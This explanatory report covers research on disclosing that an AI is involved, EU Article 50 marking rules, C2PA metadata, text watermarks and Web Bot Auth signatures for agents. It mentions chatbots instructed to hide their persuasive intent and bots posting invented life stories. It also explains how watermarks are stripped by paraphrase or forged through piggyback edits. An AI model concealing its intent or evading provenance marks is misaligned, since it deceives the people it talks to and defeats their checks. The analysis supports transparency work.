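The other early experiment used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns most by defecting while the other cooperates, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with either a person or a learning program called S++. They told about half the players the truth about whether their partner was a person or a program and lied to the rest, so they could separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect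 of the player's belief about the partner.

People cooperated 46% of the time with the program and 41% of the time with humans. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which eliminated the program's advantage. This effect appeared by the second round, whatever the partner had done in the first, and good experiences with the program did not remove it. The players' distrust was also partly self-fulfilling, because the program lowered its expectations when people defected and became less likely to seek cooperation.

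A later field experiment suggests that the 80% figure does not apply to business calls in general. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan tested a voice bot that called 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform to offer them loads. Disclosing at the start of the call that the caller was a bot reduced the share of drivers who responded by about 11 percentage points. But the *Online Appendix* shows no significant change in the share who were inclined to take a load, so disclosure may mostly have put off drivers who would have declined anyway. The drivers were also being offered possible work, which gave them more reason to stay on the line than a sales pitch would.

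### Whether people notice

People usually notice a prominent AI label, but it may not tell them anything new. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy in July 2026. One group saw no label. A second saw the EU's "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and in a banner throughout it, and 97.8% of them later remembered it. However, 29.5% of those who saw no label also remembered one, so memory is a poor test of whether a company gave notice. In every group, 98% to 99% knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

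Smaller labels are less effective. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults a news article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI image, some with a credit or label. Few could reliably recall where the picture came from, and many thought the real photograph was synthetic. Labels did little to correct these mistakes. People who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so some of the gap may come from people who already distrusted the outlet.

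Disclosure notices probably become less effective with repetition. Gausen and colleagues warn that this happens as users get used to notices in an interface (habituation), and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the same of the notices they tested. Their experiment, like most in this field, measured reactions at a single sitting. A clerk who reads the same opening line in forty emails a day will probably stop noticing it. Including something specific in the line, such as whose agent is writing, might hold the clerk's attention for longer.

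### Whether trust moves in the right direction

Ideally, a label would make people trust false statements less without changing how much they trust true ones. Labels that only identify content as AI-generated don't do this well, because they describe its origin, not its accuracy.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half of them saw a sentence at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced interest in the policy, but not support for it. The label lowered perceived accuracy less when the researchers first explained what generative AI was.

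Their experiment could not show whether the extra doubt was deserved, because everyone rated much the same material. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, therefore varied both the truth of the claim and the origin of the picture. They showed social media posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Compared with people who saw no labels, those who saw some labelled posts reacted as follows:

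| | AI-generated picture | Human-made picture |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | Believed it less | No clear change |
| False claim | Believed it less | Believed it more |

People took an AI label on a picture as a sign that the claim beside it was false, and took the absence of a label as some reassurance. For false claims with AI pictures, this raised the chance of a correct judgement from 82.1% to 84.9%. But overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. A clerk with the same habit might doubt an accurate order from an honest agent and be less wary of a fraudster's agent that doesn't disclose what it is.

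*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels also lowered belief in true claims. But labels do not always lower belief. The Debrief describes a study with more than 400 participants in which an AI label made scientific misinformation more credible and correct information less so. Some readers may take "AI" to mean objective and others to mean fake, although the label does not indicate whether a claim is true.

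How much a label lowers trust also depends on the context. Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed some to AI. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Labels may therefore lower trust most while agents and people do the same jobs side by side, as they do now.

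### Persuasion

Telling readers that an AI wrote an argument barely weakens it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase with the AI label differed from the increase with no label by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have a large effect.

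Of the readers told that an AI was the author, 94.6% believed it, compared with only 31% of those given no label who thought so, which suggests that readers had not simply ignored the label. Older readers did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points.

Earlier results conflict. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) mentions one experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. Part of the conflict may arise because researchers measure different things. Someone can rate an argument as weak because a machine wrote it and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos and colleagues measured support before and after reading, which is closer to what regulators care about.

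The 2026 experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr extends the result to live conversation. Their chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 with the AI label. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade. In that group the shift fell to 6.3 points. Its members argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they did not leave early. The researchers cannot tell which part of the extra text caused the drop. The order to hide the goal may have alarmed people most, and an honest business would have no such order to disclose.

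This is good evidence that an AI label adds little when people already know they are talking to a chatbot, but weaker evidence about people who would otherwise have believed they were talking to a human. The bots on r/changemyview relied on invented life stories, while the messages in both experiments relied on facts and evidence. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for messages that sound more personal.

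The same few words of disclosure lost Luo's chatbot most of its sales but did not hurt these chatbots' results, perhaps partly because people can hang up on a sales call. Luo's disclosed calls were much shorter, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages. But the chance to hang up cannot be the whole explanation, because Luo and colleagues found that hang-ups did not account for their result. Luo's customers were also deciding whether to spend money, while changing a survey answer is free.

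### What the discloser loses

People who disclose that they use AI tend to lose others' trust. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, as Ober reported in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the output, did not prevent the drop. Whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference either, but trust fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

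Disclosing AI use seems to lower people's opinion of the creator more than their opinion of the work. *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) presented human-written texts as the work of a person, a person with AI help, or an AI. Participants thought less of the creator when they believed AI was involved, but did not rate the content differently.

Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. This gives people a reason to disclose, but perhaps not a strong enough one. Suppose a designer loses 20% of a client's trust by disclosing AI use and 30% by being exposed. The designer then loses less trust on average by concealing it, unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. The 30% is invented, but the calculation suggests why voluntary disclosure will be patchy wherever detection is unreliable. A legal duty to disclose can add a fine for concealment,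 though disclosure would still reduce trust.

These results concern people who use AI as a tool, which observers may see as a shortcut. An organisation whose agent openly identifies itself may fare better. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's intent and instructions made people want to punish the campaign behind it, but the AI label did not. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that detailed notices about AI use and human oversight in news led readers to check sources more, as a regulator would hope. The notices also reduced trust and subscriptions, even though readers had said they preferred the detail.

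### Unlabelled material looks more human

When some material carries an AI label, people may assume that the rest is genuine. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with real photographs and half with AI images. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of all unlabelled images by 0.057. Partial labelling also made unlabelled content seem more authentic in the two experiments with 11,044 people.

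Some of this extra trust is deserved. In the German experiment, trust clearly rose for real photographs, but the rise for unlabelled AI images was too small to distinguish from chance. If that pattern holds in larger samples, labels mostly help people trust real pictures. The researchers caution that their sample was too small to settle this, and that even a small effect could matter on platforms with many unlabelled AI images.

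Telling people that labels are incomplete may not stop them from trusting unlabelled content more. In earlier work on warnings about disputed news, people found unmarked stories more credible even after researchers had explained how the labelling worked. Adding a "verified" label to checked stories removed this effect, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest trying "human-made" labels for the same purpose.

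None of these experiments involved phone calls, but the same reasoning applies. As honest firms comply with the EU's rule, clerks will get used to machines that identify themselves and will more readily assume that a caller who doesn't is a person. They will usually be right, but a fraudster can exploit that assumption by using a machine that doesn't identify itself.

### Reminders for users of companion chatbots

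Companion chatbots raise a different worry, because most of their users already know what they are talking to. New York and California want companies to remind users regularly that the chatbot is not human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a 2026 opinion piece in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders may not work and could do harm.

Knowing that a companion is artificial does not seem to prevent attachment. Laestadius told The Independent that the evidence "does not currently support" the idea that it would. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who found their conversations deeply meaningful even though they knew they were talking to a machine. People may also confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip. If so, reminding them that it is not human could encourage the confidences that build attachment.

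Some researchers argue that reminders could hurt users who take comfort from a chatbot and are saddened that it is not a person. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be no one else. In the most extreme cases, these researchers fear, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, according to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They mention a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot, though that message does not show that a reminder played any part.

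Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* argues that chatbots should stop pretending to be human and could be less human-like by default without necessarily losing their benefits. This would change how the chatbot talks throughout a conversation, instead of interrupting an intimate moment with a notice. Reminders may still help the few people who gradually forget that their companion is an AI, some of whom appeared in the *RealityTest* reports.

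The dispute remains open because the case against reminders rests on related research rather than on a trial that gave reminders to some users and withheld them from others. The researchers making this case want such research done, including on the best wording, according to Michigan State University (2026). For now, their argument justifies caution about reminders on a fixed timer, which can appear in the middle of a crisis, but it doesn't justify dropping the notice at the start or letting a chatbot deny being an AI.

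### Does disclosure sacrifice useful results?

The 2019 experiments prompted the objection that disclosure may leave everyone worse off if a bot sells as well as a proficient worker and costs less, or gets people to cooperate more than another human would. INFORMS points out that chatbots can save consumers money. A customer who, out of prejudice, refuses to deal with a competent bot may wait longer and pay more.

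Some of these benefits depend on a false belief, while others are ones people would still choose if they knew the truth. In Luo's experiment, the fall in purchases implies that about four in five of the undisclosed chatbot's sales depended on customers not knowing what it was. The seller loses those sales under disclosure, but it is unclear whether customers lose anything, because purchase counts do not show whether they needed the product or were glad they had bought it.

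Emotional support raises the same problem. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more about themselves, and felt better supported, when they believed the chatbot was a person. But someone who shares a secret because of that belief has not agreed to share it with a company's software, and may regret it later.

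The cooperation game best supports the objection. The program was a good partner, and players who cooperated more with it tended to earn more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that they were dealing with a bot and that people did better when they treated it like a human, but this made no difference. These players turned down a benefit they could have had without being deceived. Disclosure does leave people worse off here, though through their own choices, which they could learn to change.

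Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think that the people affected must decide whether the loss is worth accepting. A bot cannot ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree on a general policy beforehand. The researchers compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen so that the jury cannot favour men. The jury knows that the screen is hiding something, however, so a closer equivalent would be a helpline whose customers agree in advance that either a person or a machine may answer without telling them which. A hospital's agent that phones a stranger has no such agreement. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted by Nature Middle East (2019), would make a right to know the default in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

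Luo's late disclosure is a poor compromise. It preserves sales by letting customers warm to the agent while they believe it is human, and it would come too late to satisfy the EU's rule. Improving the agent is more promising. In the truck experiment, a bot that disclosed it was an AI and used fillers such as "um" got about as many responses as the plain undisclosed bot, and the share of drivers interested in a load was 15 percentage points higher. Some drivers may still have thought it was a person, because after calling itself an AI it introduced itself as the company's dispatcher. A better test would leave out the dispatcher introduction.

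Disclosure can also make an exchange easier. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people may find it less awkward to criticise a product to a bot, because they don't have to worry about hurting its feelings.

### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments involved agents acting inside or between institutions. The participants were mostly consumers, truck drivers and members of online survey panels. A clerk who processes orders for a supplier follows procedures, deals with the same customers for years and answers to an employer. An AI notice might affect the clerk less than a consumer, because the paperwork matters more than whether the caller is human. It might also affect the clerk more, if the supplier requires staff to check every order from a machine.

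New experiments would also need to measure different outcomes. Most of the existing ones measured trust, opinions or sales, but a supplier needs to know whether a notice helps its clerks catch more bad orders. A notice that lowers trust in all agents equally would not help the clerk spot the hospital's unauthorised order for €5,600 among fifty valid ones.

The Commission's guidelines expect a notice to name the principal. Their case for this is sensible, but these experiments neither support nor undermine it. In the truck experiment's sample recordings, the bot names its company whether or not it discloses that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told all their participants that the chatbot came from "a campaign promoting this policy", without varying or naming the sponsor.

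In a suitable experiment, researchers could send clerks the same order in four versions: with no notice, with an AI notice, with the hospital's name, and with both the notice and the name. Some orders would be genuine, some would exceed the agent's limit, and some would come from an impostor. They would count how often the clerks rang the hospital to check, and whether they checked the right orders. The hospital's name might well make clerks less careful, even with the impostor's orders.

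## Marking what an agent writes, says and does

A notice helps only people who read it, and people stop reading notices they see every day. Software can check every message, so EU law also requires AI output to carry marks that a program can detect. Providers mostly use signed metadata, which is a record attached to a file, and watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the content.

### Signed metadata

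The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind it. Suppose the hospital's agent produces a purchase order as a PDF file. The process then works roughly as follows:

1. The provider's software writes a short record stating that an AI system generated the file, and when.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short value that changes if anyone alters the content, and adds the hash to the record.
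3. It signs the record with the provider's private key and attaches it to the file.
4. The supplier's software computes the hash again, compares it with the recorded one, and checks the signature with the provider's public key.

If someone has changed the order, the hashes no longer match. The record can also include details such as the AI system's name and model version. But anyone can strip the record from the file, and a screenshot doesn't preserve it. So a file without a record may come from a person or from an AI system whose record has been lost. Text copied from a chat window can't carry a record at all.

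### The green-list watermark

A watermark in plain text has to lie in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known method in 2023, and researchers still compare newer ones with it. It works on tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model produces one at a time:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text.
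2. A secret key and the preceding text determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The software adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token, and the model then picks its next token as usual.
4. A detector with the same key later reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens.

A person who doesn't know the lists will pick green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far a text exceeds that number:

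z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens checked, g is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that number, so z counts how many standard deviations the text lies above chance. If half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and 70% of the tokens in a text are green, the results are:

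| Tokens (T) | Green tokens (g) | Expected by chance | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 70 | 50 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 140 | 100 | 7.1 | 5.7 |

About one unmarked text in seventeen would have at least 14 green tokens out of 20 by chance, so a z of 1.8 is weak evidence of a watermark. A z of 5.7 would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts. The share of green tokens is the same in every row, so the difference in z comes only from the length of the text.

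"Please quote for 40 boxes of nitrile gloves, size M, for delivery by 14 March" is about 20 tokens long. The quantity, size and date are also fixed, so the watermark can influence only a few words, and even 70% green tokens is optimistic. Commands are harder still to mark. Chan (2025) points out in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* that web services expect requests in precise formats, so a watermark that altered the format would make the request invalid.

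A detector could pool many short messages from one sender. Forty emails of 20 tokens each, with 70% of the tokens still green, would give a z-score of about 11. That would be strong evidence that a model writes for this account, but it wouldn't show which of the forty emails an employee had typed.

### The watermarks in Gemini and Claude

Google has used a newer method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini products since 2024. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark all its text with a method based on SynthID-Text, and that users could not turn this off.

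SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and gives each a random-looking value computed from the key and the preceding tokens. It then picks one through a knockout tournament that favours higher values. The detector recalculates the values in a finished text and checks whether their average is higher than expected by chance. In one configuration, each answer on its own is as likely as it would be without the watermark. Another distorts the probabilities somewhat, but its watermark is easier to detect.

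A token adds more evidence when the model had more freedom in choosing it. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) gives the formula for a tournament with one round, in which every value is 0 or 1. The chosen token has the value 1 with probability 1/2 + (1 − C)/4, where C is the chance that two independent draws from the model would produce the same token. If the model is certain of the next token, C is 1 and the probability stays at 1/2, so the token adds no evidence. If the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, C is 1/2 and the probability rises to 62.5%. A polite opening sentence therefore adds more evidence than a part number, which adds almost none.

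Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two models that anyone can download. The watermark affected the quality of prose no more than changing the random seed did. It lowered one model's correctness on code by up to three points and had no measurable effect on the other's, but the detector did little better than chance on code. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on Claude or Gemini, because neither Anthropic nor Google has released matching outputs with and without the watermark. Anthropic's assurance that its watermark doesn't affect quality is therefore plausible but unverified.

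### Removal, forgery and false alarms

Light editing weakens a watermark more than the number of changed words suggests. SynthID-Text generally computes a token's value from that token and the four before it, so replacing one token can spoil five values. If someone without the key replaces 10% of the tokens at random, 59% of the values survive (0.9⁵). The detector can't separate these from the spoiled values, so it has to average them all. Delbianco and colleagues show that the evidence shrinks with the square of the surviving share. With 10% of its tokens replaced, a 200-token text gives about as much evidence as an unedited text of 70 tokens.

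Rewriting a whole text damages its watermark more than changing part of it. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for models that use only part of their network for each token. After a separate model paraphrased the marked texts, the detector recognised 34.9% of those from one of the two models tested and 57.0% of those from the other. *Look It Up* (2026) describes a watermark that carries a short message rather than only showing whether a text is marked. The message held up reasonably well when an attacker deleted words or lightly paraphrased the text, changing up to 10% of the tokens. Inserting words more often made the detector read the wrong message.

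Better engineering won't close this gap completely. Delbianco and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that no watermark can withstand every attacker who has good enough tools for rewording a text and checking that its quality has not dropped. People want tools that remove watermarks. After Anthropic's announcement, a program advertised as removing the watermark received more than ten thousand stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

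A watermark that survives small edits is also easier to misuse. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes a "piggyback" attack, in which someone changes a few words of a marked text or inserts hate speech, and the detector still attributes the result to the model. An attacker could change "we accept your terms" to "we reject your terms" in a long letter from the hospital's agent without disturbing the watermark. Signed metadata would expose the same change. Attackers have also reverse-engineered green lists to write marked text of their own. *DualGuard* (2025) proposes combining two watermark signals so a detector can distinguish harmful text the model wrote from harmful text someone added.

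False alarms are rarer than misses. The detector in *WoE Wrote It?* flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts that had never had a watermark. At that rate, a supplier that checked 10,000 human-written letters a year could still wrongly attribute up to 110 of them to a machine. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published the error rates of its own detector. Delbianco and colleagues recommend that detectors report doubtful texts as "inconclusive", which seems right when a result could damage someone's reputation.

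A watermark is easier to hide in a synthetic voice than in text, because software can alter a sound in many ways that listeners won't notice. Chan considers audio watermarks more reliable for this reason. But phone networks compress speech and discard some of its detail, and the supplier's clerk would need software that checks for the watermark during the call. A supplier choosing such software should ask for error rates measured on phone lines, since a watermark that works in a clean recording may not survive a call.

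### Article 50(2) and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to make synthetic audio, images, video and text machine-readably marked and detectable. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December to those already on the market. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a marking method without a way to detect the marks does not comply. A firm that sells an agent under its own name may use the watermark of the underlying model's developer, but must still be able to show that its product complies.

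The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content sets out the details. It is voluntary, was drafted by independent experts, and was published by the Commission on 10 June 2026. In July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate, so providers who sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, although signing isn't conclusive proof. Providers who don't sign have to show that their own methods are good enough.

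No single technique currently meets all four of the Article's requirements (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). The Code therefore requires most content to carry both signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. It doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the description. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), free-form text needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs no mark.

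In English, 200 tokens is about 150 words, and many of the hospital agent's emails will be shorter. The limit is also low for watermarks, since in a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, texts of around 200 tokens could be too short for a firm conclusion after ordinary editing. By contrast, the hospital's PDF order can carry metadata and should have both marks.

Logging might suit short messages better. The provider stores what its system has written and compares a disputed text with the stored copies. According to *The transparency of AI-generated content* (Lomba and Sequeira Roldão, 2026), the Code treats logging as an optional extra that cannot replace a watermark. A log would identify an unusual email of only 30 tokens, but it couldn't prove that a machine wrote "Thank you for your order". The log would also contain a lot of private correspondence.

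Providers who sign the code must offer a detection tool, normally for free. They must also forbid users to remove marks, and must not sell or advertise tools for evading them, as DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains. Because text watermarks are less reliable, providers may for now limit access to their text detectors to verified experts. That reduces the harm from misread results, but it may leave the supplier's clerk unable to check a marked email. Providers must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Until then, even an expert may have to try each company's tool in turn.

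The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among them. Amazon, Perplexity and xAI, the developer of Grok, are not on the list. The law still binds these three companies if they provide such systems in the EU.

### Are clicks and web requests "outputs"?

An agent that places an order on a website mostly clicks buttons and sends web requests, the messages a program uses to fetch a page or submit a form. Chan argued in a November 2025 piece for GovAI, a research organisation, that Article 50(2) probably requires these actions to be marked too.

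Chan argues that an agent's actions can count as "outputs", which the Article requires providers of systems that generate synthetic content to mark. The Act's definition of an AI system gives examples of outputs, including "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments", and a purchase influences such an environment. The examples follow the words "such as", so the list is open. Many actions are also text, since a web request is a few structured lines. Chan concedes that this reasoning could go too far, because a model also generates the probabilities behind each token, which almost no user sees. He would therefore mark an output only where marking is useful and feasible.

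Chan thinks marking actions meets both conditions. When agents like and share political posts, people may mistake the activity for public opinion, and marks would let a platform count it separately or filter it out. For a web request, the mark could be a single added field, "AI_generated: True". He drafted wording for the Code that would have covered outgoing web requests and any action in a browser.

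The European Commission's final guidelines reject this reading. An agent's action needs a mark only if it results in AI-generated audio, images, video or text that people can perceive. Article 50(2) doesn't cover web requests or browser actions that aren't meant to be perceived directly, or messages between agents that no person sees. The Code doesn't appear to cover them either, since Slaughter and May (2026) list the outputs within its scope as audio, images, video and text.

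The Commission's reading fits the Article's opening words, which concern systems that generate content, and it means providers don't have to mark millions of requests that nobody will look at. But it works poorly for Chan's example of likes. People see a thousand likes as a number beside a post, and that number can mislead them as much as a thousand comments would. The guidelines cover the comments but not the clicks behind the likes. A court could still prefer Chan's reading, because the guidelines are not binding. Until one does, providers have little legal reason to mark actions.

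The hospital's agent can therefore email a supplier, phone it and order from its website. Of these steps, only the order needs no mark, even though it commits the hospital's money. A mandatory field would have been a modest improvement at best, since anyone who controls the agent could delete it. To address this, Chan suggests that recipients could refuse requests without a mark they can verify. Signed web requests rely on the same idea.

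### A false mark on a real person's words

Suppose a nurse emails a journalist about faulty hospital equipment. Someone who wanted to discredit the nurse could attach a record attributing the email to an AI system. Chan gives this kind of attack as a reason a mark needs proof of both authenticity (a known provider made it) and integrity (nobody has changed it since). He also warns that an attacker could alter the mark on an AI-generated intimate image so that the victim appeared to have made it.

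Digitally signing metadata exposes both attacks. The false record on the nurse's email would lack a valid signature from any provider, and the altered record on the image would fail the signature check. This works only if the journalist's software rejects unsigned records and has a trustworthy list of providers' public keys. Chan leaves open who should vouch for those keys.

A watermark can't offer the same protection, because it holds too little data to contain a signature. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, while many watermarks signal only their presence. Chan suggests that a watermark could instead point to verification data on a website. *VOW* (2026) describes a detector whose positive results show that a text matches a key the provider committed to in advance. This guards against a provider making up a result, but it doesn't show that the nurse used the provider's model.

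The attacker may not need to forge anything. He could paste the nurse's email into a chatbot that watermarks its text, ask for a more polished version, and circulate that version as the original. The detector would find the watermark, and readers would wrongly conclude that the nurse's story was machine-made. Delbianco and colleagues stress that a positive result does not establish who submitted, edited or endorsed a text. The nurse's best evidence would be the dated original email in the journalist's inbox.

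### Text that people and machines write together

The European Commission treats content that mixes human and AI material as synthetic, but exempts standard editing, such as correcting grammar, slightly polishing style and translating. Summaries must be marked, as must paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning. Software often can't determine whether a request is exempt. Anthropic's watermark covers everything that new Claude models write, including exempt edits.

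In *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark shows that the model was involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited a person's. An employee who writes a long complaint to a supplier and asks Claude to improve it may end up with a marked letter, even though the ideas are the employee's. If Claude drafts the complaint and the employee rewrites every sentence, the mark will probably disappear, even though the ideas are Claude's.

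An early draft of the Code would have required organisations that publish AI content to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" material. The final version dropped this requirement, although it offers separate icons for generated and modified content. Dropping it was sensible because human and machine work are hard to separate.

Under Article 50(4), an organisation that uses an AI system to generate published text on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer has to examine the substance and at least check the facts, so a spelling check isn't enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies. The rule doesn't cover the hospital's letters to its suppliers, because private business correspondence isn't published,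 but it would be a good model for them.

### Credit lines in shared code

Programmers often label AI contributions in plain words. Git, the program that most software projects use to track changes, stores a short message with each change, and some coding agents add a line to that message naming the AI system as a co-author. This line may be the only label for code, because the Commission's guidelines exempt source code from marking, including comments that are integral to it, and the SynthID-Text detector hardly worked on code.

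Like a sentence at the foot of an email, the line is easy to add and read, but a contributor can delete it or add it falsely. Git lets contributors sign their changes, and the signature covers the message, so a project can detect later tampering with a signed change, but not whether the contributor left the line out from the start.

Even an accurate credit line leaves out much of what a maintainer wants to know. A "Co-authored by" line naming an AI system could mean that the system suggested one variable name or wrote the whole change without supervision. A more useful line would name the agent and the person who reviewed the change.

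## How an agent proves its identity to other systems

A browser or an agent identifies itself to a website with a user-agent string, which is easy to fake. Even honest agents sometimes send a misleading one. For example, an agent that works through the Chromium browser may have to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly, as Meunier and Major explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

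Many websites also check a request's IP address, the number that shows where on the internet it came from. But cloud companies reassign the addresses they rent out, so a list of one agent's addresses soon goes out of date. An agent could instead use a password, but it would have to arrange this with every site it visits, and each site that stored the password would be another place to steal it from.

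Meunier and Major's document is a draft of Web Bot Auth, a protocol that lets automated programs sign their web requests. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google. Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted it on 1 September 2026. According to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026), companies had by then been using earlier versions for more than a year.

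### Signing the hospital's order

Suppose the hospital runs its own purchasing agent. The hospital generates a key pair, keeps the private key on the agent's server, and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own domain, agents.hospital.example. When the agent places the €4,200 order on the supplier's website, its software adds three header fields (lines of metadata) to the web request.

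| Header field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | `sig=` and the HTTPS address of agents.hospital.example | Shows where to find the public key |
| `Signature-Input` | `sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path" "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig");created=1796119200;expires=1796119260;keyid="...";tag="web-bot-auth"` | Lists the signed parts of the request, the time limits and the key |
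| `Signature` | `sig=` and a long string of characters | Holds the signature itself |

The names in brackets are the signed parts. `@authority` is the supplier's domain, `@method` shows that the agent is submitting data rather than only fetching a page, and `@path` is the page that receives the order. `content-digest` is another header field, containing a hash of the order's text. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970, so this signature is valid from 10:00 to 10:01 UTC on 1 December 2026. `keyid` is a hash of the public key.

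The supplier's server then does the following:

1. It fetches the list of keys from the hospital's domain, unless it already has a recent copy.
2. It picks the key on that list whose hash matches `keyid`.
3. It reassembles the signed parts from the request it received and checks the signature against them.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired and that the hash matches the order.
5. It records the hospital's address as the sender and applies its own rules, such as a limit on requests per minute.

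In the second step, the server must search only the list at the address given in the request. If it searched every key it had ever stored, an attacker could publish a key on his own domain, sign an order with it, and give the hospital's address in the request. The server would find the key among those it had stored and attribute the order to the hospital. The hospital couldn't detect or stop this, because the server would never have opened the hospital's list.

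The protocol's minimum requirement is much weaker than this example. An agent has to sign only the site's domain and its own `Signature-Agent` field, so the signature will work for any request to the same site until it expires. Encryption hides requests from most outsiders, but a company that relays the supplier's traffic could copy the signature from a request for a catalogue page and attach it to an order. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check for reused signatures, as Rijo notes.

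The hash of the order is also optional, because most automated programs only fetch pages and a compulsory hash would slow down those that send large amounts of data. Omitting it is reasonable for a search engine, but a supplier should refuse any purchase order without it. Someone who handled the request on its way could otherwise change the amount and leave the signature valid.
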